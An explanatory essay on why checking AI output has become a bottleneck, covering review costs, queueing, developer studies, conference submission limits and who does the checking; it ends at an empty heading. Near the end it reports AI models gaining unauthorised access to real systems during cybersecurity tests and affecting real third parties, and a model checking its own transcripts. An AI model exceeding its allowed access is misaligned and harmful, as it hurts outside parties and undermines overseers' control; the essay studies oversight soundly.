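# Human verification of AI output as a bottleneck: who checks changing models, and how

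## What checking AI output involves and why it is scarce

Verifying AI output means checking whether something an AI system has produced, such as an answer to a customer, a piece of code or a note on a patient's visit, is correct and fit for its purpose. People have always had to check each other's work, but the effort needed to produce it used to make checking easier. A plausible report took days to write, so few arrived, and the effort behind each one was some evidence that the author was serious. Ma (2026) makes this point about scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, and it holds for most office work too. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a plausible report in minutes. Reading it critically has not sped up nearly as much, so the scarce input is now the time of people who can tell a right answer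 from a wrong one.

Those people do two different jobs. Verification gives a verdict on one output, while model evaluation uses a set of checked outputs to estimate how a model behaves in general. A firm deciding whether to send a particular letter has to verify that letter. If it is choosing between two models, it needs an evaluation, and may discard the test letters afterwards. The two jobs compete for the time of the same lawyers, nurses and engineers, because evaluations also require verdicts on individual outputs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from real tasks in 44 occupations, professionals compared AI work with a human expert's work on 220 tasks. Each model produced three versions of each task and three graders judged each version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. One comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could save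 some time by ranking several models' work in one sitting, but the evaluation still took as much as 2,000 professional hours per model, without producing any documents for clients to use.

### A running case: 10,000 answers a week

An organisation that answers written questions from the public might have an AI draft 10,000 answers a week. Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes. The reviewer opens the sources, confirms the facts and reads the answer as the recipient would. With 100 reviewer hours a week, the organisation can check 500 answers, or one in twenty. Checking all of them would take 2,000 hours, the working week of about fifty people.

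Suppose one draft in ten is wrong and the 500 checked answers are typical, so 450 are correct and 50 are wrong. A false accept is a wrong output that the checker passes, and a false reject is a correct output that the checker fails. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the checker passes, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that the checker fails. (Some writers treat finding an error as the positive result, which swaps the two meanings, so it helps to check which convention a study uses.) With a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%, the reviewers pass 432 correct answers and reject 18, and they stop 40 wrong answers and pass 10. Another 950 wrong answers are among the 9,500 that nobody checked, so the review team catches only 40 of the week's 1,000 errors.

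The 500 checks achieve very little as verification, but they are very useful as evaluation, because 500 verdicts on randomly chosen answers give the error rate to within about three percentage points. A verdict on one answer remains valid for that answer, but the error rate describes the system that wrote the answers. That makes it a moving target, since the provider may swap in a different model version, the organisation may rewrite its instructions to the model, or the public may start asking about something new. The measured error rate may then no longer apply to the answers being written.

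Reviewers' habits can go out of date in the same way. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check short briefs of figures from company filings, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer mostly skipped the checking, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer was a single model with the costs of checking stated in its prompt, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about people. Still, checking less when errors seem rare is a simple enough mechanism to be a concern for anyone whose estimate of the error rate is based on last month's model.

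### What settles a check

Twelve minutes is a figure for one sort of question. How long a check takes depends mostly on what can settle it.

| What settles the check | Example | Plausible time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| A program that runs | Automated tests on a new function | Seconds |
| A proof checker | A theorem in a formal language | Seconds to hours of machine time, once a formal version exists |
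| A source to look up | A revenue figure against the company's filing | About 3 minutes |
| Expert judgement | A legal memo, a care plan | One to two hours |
| An outcome that arrives later | Advice to invest in a start-up | Years, though reading the advice takes an hour |

These are rough figures. The three minutes is the time assigned to a lookup in Lijo's experiment. The range for expert judgement includes 109 minutes, the average time GDPval's professionals took to review a piece of work for the first time.

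Most real outputs belong in several rows at once. A program can confirm that the answer to a school mathematics problem is right, but a teacher has to judge whether the problem suits the syllabus and reads clearly to a fifteen-year-old. In *VeriMath* (2026), a system that writes such problems, the automatic verifier accepted 94.0% of items, while mathematics educators passed about 56%. The second figure is rough because the educators worked from a set of 50 items per model. Besides a correct answer, they required each item to match its assigned learning outcome and score well for level and clarity. The verifier checked much of an item's correctness but left much of its fitness for purpose to the teachers, so its acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many items are suitable for use.

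For the last row of the table, extra reading helps little. A reviewer can read an investment memo five times and still not know whether the company will survive.

### What it costs to make and to check

The most direct measurement of the imbalance comes from *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026). Seven language models wrote misleading news articles, and an AI agent with web search fact-checked them. Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, a ratio of 12.4. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for articles by Grok-4.1-Fast, almost entirely because the models' writing costs differed. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model had written the article, and web searches made up about two-thirds of that.

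This comparison has two limits. First, the articles were meant to deceive, unlike ordinary business output. However, *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) gives a similar ratio for text not meant to mislead: generating 250 clinical notes cost $2.50, and checking them with a model cost $26.78. The paper estimates that 58% of the checking cost went to writing the model's short verdicts. The rest went to reading its input, since each of several checking prompts included the full transcript of the consultation. Second, the checker of the deceptive articles was a machine, and Huang and colleagues partly estimated its costs from the length of its transcripts. A human checker costs far more. Twelve minutes at $50 an hour is $10, roughly 690 times the price of writing one of those articles.

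When checking takes this much more work than generating, extra generation stops helping. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, derives this result for systems that propose and verify candidate results, finding that their rate of discovery then depends mainly on how many candidates the verifier can check. Likewise, in the running case, doubling the drafts to 20,000 a week leaves the number of checks at 500 and halves the share that anyone reads.

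All of these ratios set checking against machine generation. Set against human work, checking looks cheap. GDPval's experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt, so reviewing took 27% of the time of doing. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, took about four and a half minutes, which makes it 90 times faster than the expert until somebody has to look at the result. Patwardhan and colleagues then add the review, plus a full redo whenever the draft is not good enough:

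expected time = model time + review time + (1 − p) × human time

Here p is the share of drafts that graders preferred to the expert's own work, which was 39% for GPT-5. The total time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which reduces the speedup from 90 times to 1.12 times. Allowing repeated attempts raises it to 1.39. For GPT-4o, an older model, the single-attempt speedup was 0.87, so the expert would have finished sooner alone.

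Newer models win far more of these comparisons, and the formula understates their benefit because it counts a full redo for drafts that a small edit might have saved. But Lijo points out that one limit does not depend on the model's quality. Even if every draft were perfect, the expert would still spend 109 minutes confirming that. As long as people review every output at the same pace, better drafting cannot raise the speedup above about 3.6 (404 divided by 113.5).

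### The Catalini, Hui and Wu model

In February 2026, Catalini, Hui and Wu modeled this imbalance across a whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.) They treat the economy as a long list of tasks and compare two costs for each.

The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, both public and proprietary. More computing power or data makes every task cheaper to automate. A firm hands a task to AI once this cost drops below the human wage.

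The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t_fb / S

where w is the expert's wage, t_fb is the delay before the truth about the output shows, and S is the expert's stock of experience. The delay is milliseconds for a compiler error, the message a programmer gets when code will not build, and years for a venture investment. It is the odd term in the formula, since nobody pays an expert to watch an investment for seven years. Catalini and colleagues justify it as a period of liability, during which the person who approved the output remains answerable for an error that nobody has found yet. Experience shortens the delay in effect, because a seasoned checker can foresee how things will turn out. A firm pays for verification only when c_H is below a budget B, the most it will spend on assurance for that task.

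If AI can do seven out of ten tasks for less than the human wage, people can affordably check five, and four tasks are on both lists, then the verifiable share is 0.4. This is the fraction of tasks that are both worth automating and affordable to check. The measurability gap is the fraction AI can do cheaply minus the fraction people can affordably check, or 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The gap understates the exposure, because three tasks in ten are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The subtraction offsets one of those three with the one task that people can affordably check but AI cannot yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and use the gap as a gauge of pressure.

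The prediction is that as computing power grows, the share of tasks that AI can do will approach 100%. The share that people can check depends on wages, delays and experience, which do not grow as fast. Experience may even shrink if AI takes over the junior work that gives people experience. Firms will then deploy unchecked output whenever the loss they would bear is smaller than the cost of checking, and others will bear any further damage.

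The formula also implies that a better checker can cost more per check, which Catalini and colleagues call "verification cost disease." In the running example, where looking up the answer reveals the truth immediately, t_fb/S is the time a check takes. A junior reviewer with S = 1 earns $50 an hour and takes 12 minutes, so each check costs $10. A senior reviewer with twice the experience takes six minutes. If pay rose in proportion to experience, the senior would earn $100 an hour and a check would still cost $10. But if pay rose faster, as S to the power 1.5, the senior would earn about $141 an hour and each check would cost $14.14. A weekly budget of $5,000 would then cover 353 senior checks, compared with 500 junior ones.

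The senior may still be worth the higher cost per check if the organisation has money to spare but is short of hours, because 100 senior hours yield 1,000 checks and 100 junior hours yield 500. The formula also leaves out accuracy. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and the junior catches 60% of wrong answers while the senior catches 90%. A hundred junior checks cost $1,000 and find six errors, at about $167 each. A hundred senior checks cost $1,414 and find nine, at about $157 each, so the senior is cheaper per error found. The exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration. Catalini and colleagues assume that expert pay rises faster than expert speed and work out the consequences, but do not estimate how often this happens.

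### How far the premises hold

A lot of AI output is easier to check than to produce, and Catalini and colleagues' model accounts for this. They give mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures as cases where people can use an AI's answer without understanding how it got there. Proofs are the better example, since confirming a protein structure can require laboratory work. They also think ease of checking explains where AI was first widely adopted. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray lists these early uses as summaries, images and code, which a user can judge quickly.

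In the model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a person has to inspect some fraction of whatever the AI produces, so checking effort grows in proportion to output. Better AI shrinks that fraction, but doubling the output still doubles the checking. However, Liang says that human checking effort can stay constant as output grows if automated tests or formal proofs can settle correctness. People still have to specify what they want, because a test that can identify a right answer doesn't determine which question to ask.

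The effort of checking can also fall, sometimes sharply. In mathematics, the shortage of checkers is older than AI. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. Lean, a widely used proof checker, can reduce that reliance, but only after someone has translated the proof into its formal language, which used to be very slow. A post on John D. Cook's blog, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), recalls a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page. Allowing 20 times as much for research mathematics, OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would have taken 132,800 person-hours to formalise. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours.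 The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison sets person-hours against what look like clock hours, so the drop of "four orders of magnitude" is a loose estimate. Even a much smaller drop would show that the effort of checking is not fixed.

Outside mathematics, the gains are smaller and can come with more missed errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of them deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation by a language model. Both kinds of help made people faster than having the full article. The paragraphs did so without reducing accuracy, but people given explanations accepted more answers and missed more of the errors. The test was unfavorable to explanations because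 the model was told to justify the answer it was given, right or wrong. The study also found early signs that the full article is still the safer choice for complicated answers.

A scientific paper presents its argument as prose, so each reviewer has to work out again which evidence supports which claim. To reduce this repeated work, Ma proposes that authors also record their claims, evidence and assumptions as a linked structure alongside the paper. The author would do this once, and every later checker would have less to do. The proposal is so far only a proof of concept.

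Faster checking may matter more than better drafting, according to Lijo's model of a single worker. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes to repair it, c the minutes somebody loses later if it is missed, and q the share of drafts with an error. Checking is worthwhile only while q is above a threshold, κ/(c − R), and the best time to spend on a draft is κ × ln(q/threshold). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. If one draft in ten is wrong, the best check lasts 12.3 minutes, close to the running case. If the AI improves to one wrong draft in a hundred, the best check lasts under a minute, but missed errors remain at 0.85% of drafts because the worker checks less. If the AI instead stays at one in ten and errors take half as long to find, the best check falls to 7.9 minutes and missed errors fall to 0.42%. The exact figures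 depend on a particular assumption about how searching finds errors, and the logarithmic rule failed in Lijo's own trials with other assumptions. The model also assumes that the worker has time to check every draft, which the 100 reviewer hours do not allow.

Catalini, Hui and Wu's argument depends most on the premise that verification is "biologically bottlenecked" while automation is not. Human hours are limited, but whether they limit verification depends on who or what does the verifying. Catalini and colleagues settle part of that question by definition, because once a check becomes measurable, like passing an automated test, they reclassify it from verification to execution. Human checking is bound to look irreducible if every check that a machine takes over no longer counts as verification. They do consider AI that checks AI, and expect it to create false confidence because the two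 systems share blind spots. That concern is reasonable, but they represent it in the model as a penalty that they assume is large, without estimating its size.

Ma has a better reason to doubt that stronger AI will fix the problem by itself. Paper mills and careless authors will keep using whatever is cheap and plausible, however good the best systems become, and somebody has to sift what they send. So people will probably still have to do some of the checking, and how much will differ from one kind of work to another. For the 10,000 answers, it depends on how many of the 12 minutes checkers spend on facts that a program could look up, and how many they spend deciding whether the answer would help the person who asked.

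## Measuring whether reviewers keep up

A review team can tell whether it is keeping up from five records: how many outputs arrive, how long each check takes, how long each output waits before its check starts, what share gets a check (and how thorough a check), and which errors turn up afterwards. The first two give the load, which is the incoming work as a fraction of what the reviewers can do:

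load = arrivals × checking time / reviewer hours

For the 10,000 weekly answers, the load is 10,000 × 0.2 / 100 = 20, so the reviewers would need twenty times the hours they have. If they tried to check every answer, they would end the first week with 9,500 waiting, or 19 weeks of work, and the backlog would grow by the same amount every week. In practice the organisation will let most answers go out unchecked and hold back only the ones it considers risky, so whether the reviewers keep up depends on how many it holds back.

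### Why a queue worsens suddenly

Suppose one reviewer handles every answer about disability benefits, and none of these may go out unread. In a 40-hour week that reviewer can do 200 checks of 12 minutes. The simplest queue model, known as M/M/1, gives the average wait. It assumes that answers arrive at random moments, that checking times vary randomly around their average, and that one person does all the checking. If ρ is the load,

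mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × checking time

| Answers a week | Load | Wait, in checking times | Wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45% | 0.8 | 10 minutes |
| 150 | 75% | 3 | 36 minutes |
| 180 | 90% | 9 | 1.8 hours |
| 190 | 95% | 19 | 3.8 hours |
| 198 | 99% | 99 | 19.8 hours |

Going from 90 answers to 180 doubles the work but makes the wait 11 times longer. Another 18 answers make it 11 times longer again. This happens because the reviewer clears backlogs in spare time, and has less of it as the load rises. At 45% load, the reviewer has 22 free hours a week to recover from a busy morning, compared with four hours at 90% and 24 minutes at 99%.

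The formula comes from counting the answers ahead of a new one. In this model, the chance that n answers are ahead is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, so the average number ahead is ρ/(1 − ρ). Each takes one checking time on average. At a load of 100% or more, the queue keeps growing and there is no stable average.

Actual waits for review can be shorter or longer than the formula's estimate. They would be half as long if every check took exactly 12 minutes, and they are also shorter when several reviewers share one queue. They are longer when work arrives in batches, such as when an AI system runs overnight and delivers all its drafts at nine in the morning. A team should therefore measure its own waits and use the formula as a warning that the wait may be acceptable at 80% load but much longer at 95%.

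A team without timestamps can still estimate how long answers wait for review. By Little's law, the average number of items waiting in almost any stable queue equals the arrival rate times the average wait. If 180 answers arrive each 40-hour week and spot counts find eight waiting on average, the average wait is 8/180 of a week, or about 1.8 working hours.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that reviewers under pressure keep checking at the same pace. Reviewers with a long queue can shorten it by reading less closely or approving work without checking it. Shorter waits may therefore mean that checking has improved or that it has nearly stopped, so the team also has to record how much it checked and how thoroughly.

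### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked most of these quantities at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that other developers can review before someone merges it into the main version. The study's latest version, from December 2026, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

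The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not account for all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, relative to colleagues in the same months, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and the rest of that gain came as developers used it more. The rest of the 2.09-fold increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. Even the 1.46 estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

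Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. That understates the extra reading, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the mandate. When people did review, they also commented less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the record doesn't show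 whether it did.

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310. There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about as many pull requests as before, which fits the finding that the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout. Most of the additional pull requests got no human comments, and the number that no person reviewed at all rose from roughly 11 to 99.

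He and colleagues measured the time from a developer's first saved change to the end of the process for the company's pull requests. They tracked the 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten were finished. Across all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among those that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and in 2026 it was still about 73. The overall figure fell because fewer pull requests went through this slower kind of review, so the drop does not show that reviewers had caught up.

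This did not lead to an obvious rise in errors. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of the total. He and his colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code more often. Within a week of merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests they were busier in general.

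He and his colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage. The company's AI label may favor safer changes, and growing volume can dilute the share of reverts. Neither measure captures outages or code that has become hard to maintain. Errors may also have gone unnoticed because fewer people were looking for them. Closely reading a random sample of the unreviewed changes would have given better evidence, as would testing how many faults the automated reviewers caught.

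The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI because it paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. He and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

### From code to releases

At this company, the shortage of reviewers led to lighter checking, but the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Elsewhere, a shortage might instead leave work unfinished.

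Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied how far AI's gains reach among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI privately. The figures below come from the version of 27 May 2026, and the abstract of National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35275 gives the same main results. The figures show the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

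| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Some press accounts instead report 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. These figures come from the same paper but cover only agents that work alongside the developer, although LeadDev attributes them to autonomous agents.

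Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review, coordination and design. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI multiplies the earlier stage's output by A while human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

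[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Taking θ = 0.5 as an illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Human effort seems likely to limit software output, but these results don't prove that review is the limiting step. The steepest fall in the table, from 17.3 times the lines to 3.9 times the files, happens before a reviewer sees anything, and may be partly because AI writes longer code. Another large fall comes between pull requests and projects, but a developer can do twice as much work on the same project, so the figure for projects might have stayed low even with unlimited reviewers. Similarly, a team that releases a new version every month can put more into each release without releasing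 more often.

The estimate of 0.25 does not settle the matter either, because Demirer and colleagues obtain it by fitting a model that assumes human effort holds back the later stages. It measures how strong the bottleneck would have to be to produce the observed decline, but a different cause could produce a similar pattern.

Weak demand is one such cause. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps mostly rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not yet discovered them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish the two. In either case, faster code review would not have created more users. The study leaves out most software that companies build for internal use, which may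 already have users waiting for it when it is finished.

To show that review is a bottleneck, a firm would need to find that work awaiting review piles up while reviewers are busy, and that adding reviewer time increases finished output. He et al. provide much of the first kind of evidence for their company. Neither study tested what happens when a firm adds reviewers.

### The verification burden in office work

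Most office work leaves less of a record than code does. A memo usually has no equivalent of a pull request, so the time people spend checking AI drafts tends to go unrecorded. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, uses the term "verification burden" for the mental effort of regaining control over work that a person has partly handed to AI but is still responsible for. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports her argument under a headline about errors erasing AI's productivity gains. The article refers to surveys but gives no figures for the time saved, the time spent checking, or the difference between them.

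GDPval, OpenAI's test on real professional tasks, provides such figures, and they do not support the headline as a general rule. After counting review time and full redos, experts working with GPT-4o were slower than experts working alone, but those working with GPT-5 were about 12% faster. Whether checking cancels out the gain therefore depends on how often the drafts are good enough. The test also had professionals judge the work carefully, so the figures may not apply to a tired employee at the end of the day.

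Feigh's explanation of why checking is tiring is more convincing than the headline. People writing a document usually know when it is finished, but people checking one have no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, what the error would look like or where it would be. Lijo's formula for the best checking time gives them a stopping point, but it requires the error rate and the average time needed to find an error, and few office workers know either.

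*AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. The figure includes anyone who has ever done so and doesn't show how often they did, but it means that the time people now spend checking is a poor measure of how much checking the work needs. In one case, Deloitte Australia apologised for errors in a A$440,000 report to the federal government, some of which AI had generated.

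Skipped checks also distort measurements of time saved, because someone else may have to fix the mistakes. Suppose AI saves someone 30 minutes on each memo they write, but one memo in ten contains a mistake that a colleague spends five hours tracing and repairing. The average saving is zero, although the writer's timesheet shows 30 minutes saved on every memo. Scientific American describes a similar problem in software, where engineers end up helping co-workers who have built incomplete programs with AI.

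A firm could measure its own balance by asking staff to log, for a few weeks, the minutes they spend prompting, checking and repairing AI-assisted documents. The people who receive the documents would also have to log their corrections. The economists Fahn and Li recommend making this work visible so that firms can reward it, for example by crediting an employee who catches a subtle error. They also recommend moving some of the checking earlier, by specifying what counts as correct before the AI starts. Specifying this in advance works best for tasks with clear requirements, and leaves out much of the judgement that makes office work hard to check.

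### Limiting what comes in

If reviewers can't speed up, a conference may be able to reduce the number of submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for 2027. Its *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, makes submissions public under their authors' names, and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* justifies these rules on the grounds that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them.

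The two previous STOC conferences each drew about 800 submissions. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new limits. Shortly before the video deadline, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions, or about 17 for each of the 99 program committee members, who also call on outside reviewers.

The cap could not prevent this, because it limits papers per author and not the number of authors. In principle, 333 people writing alone could have filled the list with five papers each. The cap may still have kept the total lower, but there is no way to know by how much. It disadvantages productive researchers who have a sixth good paper and students whose supervisor has already reached the limit.

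The video requirement creates more work for authors than for reviewers. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for an earlier conference. The 2027 rules don't require polish, but even at four hours each, 1,665 videos would take authors about 6,700 hours. Reviewers have little extra work because, under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they do not have to watch the videos. However, they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

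Requiring a video restores some of the effort that a submission used to take. An author who understands a proof may be able to explain it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't has to learn it first. But the video is only evidence about the author's understanding, and a clearly explained proof can still be wrong. The rule also penalises people who understand their work but present it badly. Authors who need an exception can ask the committee chair.

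ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, has set a looser cap of 20 papers per author. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before, so the cap can't remove much of the volume. A second rule ties submissions more directly to the supply of reviewers by letting each author submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. Papers with no qualified author made up about 20% of submissions in 2026. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had a committee member as an author.

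This second rule most hurts newcomers and established researchers from other fields, and ICLR acknowledges that many of their papers were excellent. The rule also gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer "gift authorships", lending their names to papers they did not work on. Even with both rules in place, ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, by STOC's count, up from 20,000 the year before.

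Rationing can also happen without an announced rule, when people stop relying on something that has become too easy to produce. Narayanan collects examples in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*. The best documented is a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a site where clients hire freelance workers. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of hearing back by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. But the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by 51%, and employers gave more weight to work history. This spares employers from judging letters that are no longer very informative, but it probably hurts good applicants who have no history on the site yet, since a well-tailored letter used to be one of the few ways they could stand out.

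The organisation with 10,000 answers to send cannot limit its intake as freely as a conference or an employer can. If it sent only the 500 answers it had time to check, 9,500 people a week would wait for a reply, including roughly 8,550 whose draft answers were already correct.

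## Choosing who does the checking

An organisation that cannot reduce the amount of AI output it has to check can still choose who checks it. The table compares each kind of checker's usual skill, independence from whoever made the output, access to information, available time, and liability if a wrong output gets through. Contracts and national law can change any of these, especially liability.

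| Checker | Skill | Independence | Access | Time | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who prompted the model | Varies | Low | Knows the purpose and background | Little, since the aim was to save time | Usually answers for the result |
| Colleague | Close to the author's | Moderate | Shared files | Competes with their own work | Shared with the author |
| Paid annotator | General | Fairly high | Only what the task shows | As much as the client buys | Little |
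| Domain expert | High in the subject | Depends on who pays | Depends on the contract | Scarce and expensive | High if they sign the work |
| Developer's own staff | High on the model | Low | Nearly everything | Release dates limit it | Falls mostly on the employer |
| Outside evaluator | High on testing | Moderate to high | What the developer grants | Days to months | Mostly reputation |
| Government institute | High on testing | High commercially | What the developer grants or the law requires | Days to weeks | Public accountability |
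| User who reports a fault | Knows their own case | High | The output and its consequences | Comes after release | Often bears the loss |

The person who prompted the model knows things that no outsider can look up. A caseworker who asks for a letter about a housing payment may know that the claimant moved in March, and will notice if the draft uses the old rent. A stranger would find the same letter fluent and consistent. But the caseworker asked for a draft to save time, and may not check it carefully. Lockey and Gillespie report that 66% of employees have relied on AI output without evaluating it. A colleague has less reason to approve the letter without checking it, but has other work to do.

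Liability changes how people check. A doctor who approves a wrong dose could lose a licence, whereas an annotator on a labelling platform may lose a fee. The doctor therefore has more reason to look closely, but also to reject a borderline answer that was correct. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell insurance on the outcomes of AI work, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service".

Users are the largest group of checkers and cost the organisation almost nothing. In the running case, 960 wrong answers go out each week, 950 of them unchecked and 10 passed by reviewers. If one in ten recipients of these answers complained, the organisation would learn of 96 errors, more than twice the 40 that its reviewers stop. But these complaints would be a biased sample. People wrongly told they qualify for a payment have little reason to complain, and people wrongly turned down may believe the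 answer. Complaints can show reviewers where to look, but their number is a poor estimate of the error rate.

A developer's own staff can miss things even though they can see almost everything. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August because they were gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and they found a fourth incident in the missing transcripts.

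Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incidents as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours, so the company had little choice but to use a model, even though this meant Claude was checking its own behavior.

Government institutes have no product to sell, but they too can make mistakes when testing. The UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. The model also ran without the cyber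 safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. The institute designed the test and Anthropic trained the model, so an injured third party could reasonably blame either. A testing agreement should settle beforehand who pays for such damage.

### What an expert's verdict costs

The labour cost of a verdict is the hourly pay multiplied by the hours each person spends judging the item and the number of people who judge it. At an assumed $50 an hour, the roughly 2,000 hours of grading that GDPval needed would cost about $100,000 for one model. At $150, a more plausible rate for some lawyers or doctors, they would cost $300,000. Grading the next model would cost the same amount again.

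Cheaper annotators help if the organisation gives them the parts of a check that they can do. Suppose eight of the 12 minutes are spent looking up facts and four judging whether the answer suits the person who asked. An annotator on $20 an hour could do the first part for $2.67 and an expert on $50 an hour could do the second for $3.33, so a check would cost $6 instead of $10. More importantly, 100 expert hours would then cover 1,500 answers, with another 200 hours from annotators. If the expert didn't trust the lookups and spent two minutes per answer rechecking them, those 100 hours would cover only 1,000 answers.

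Sometimes the material for a test costs more than the checker. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports one such case from Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp. A client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious flaws that nobody had published. Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could search the open internet for new flaws. That would be cheaper, but the model would be attacking other people's software during the test.

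### A few days before release

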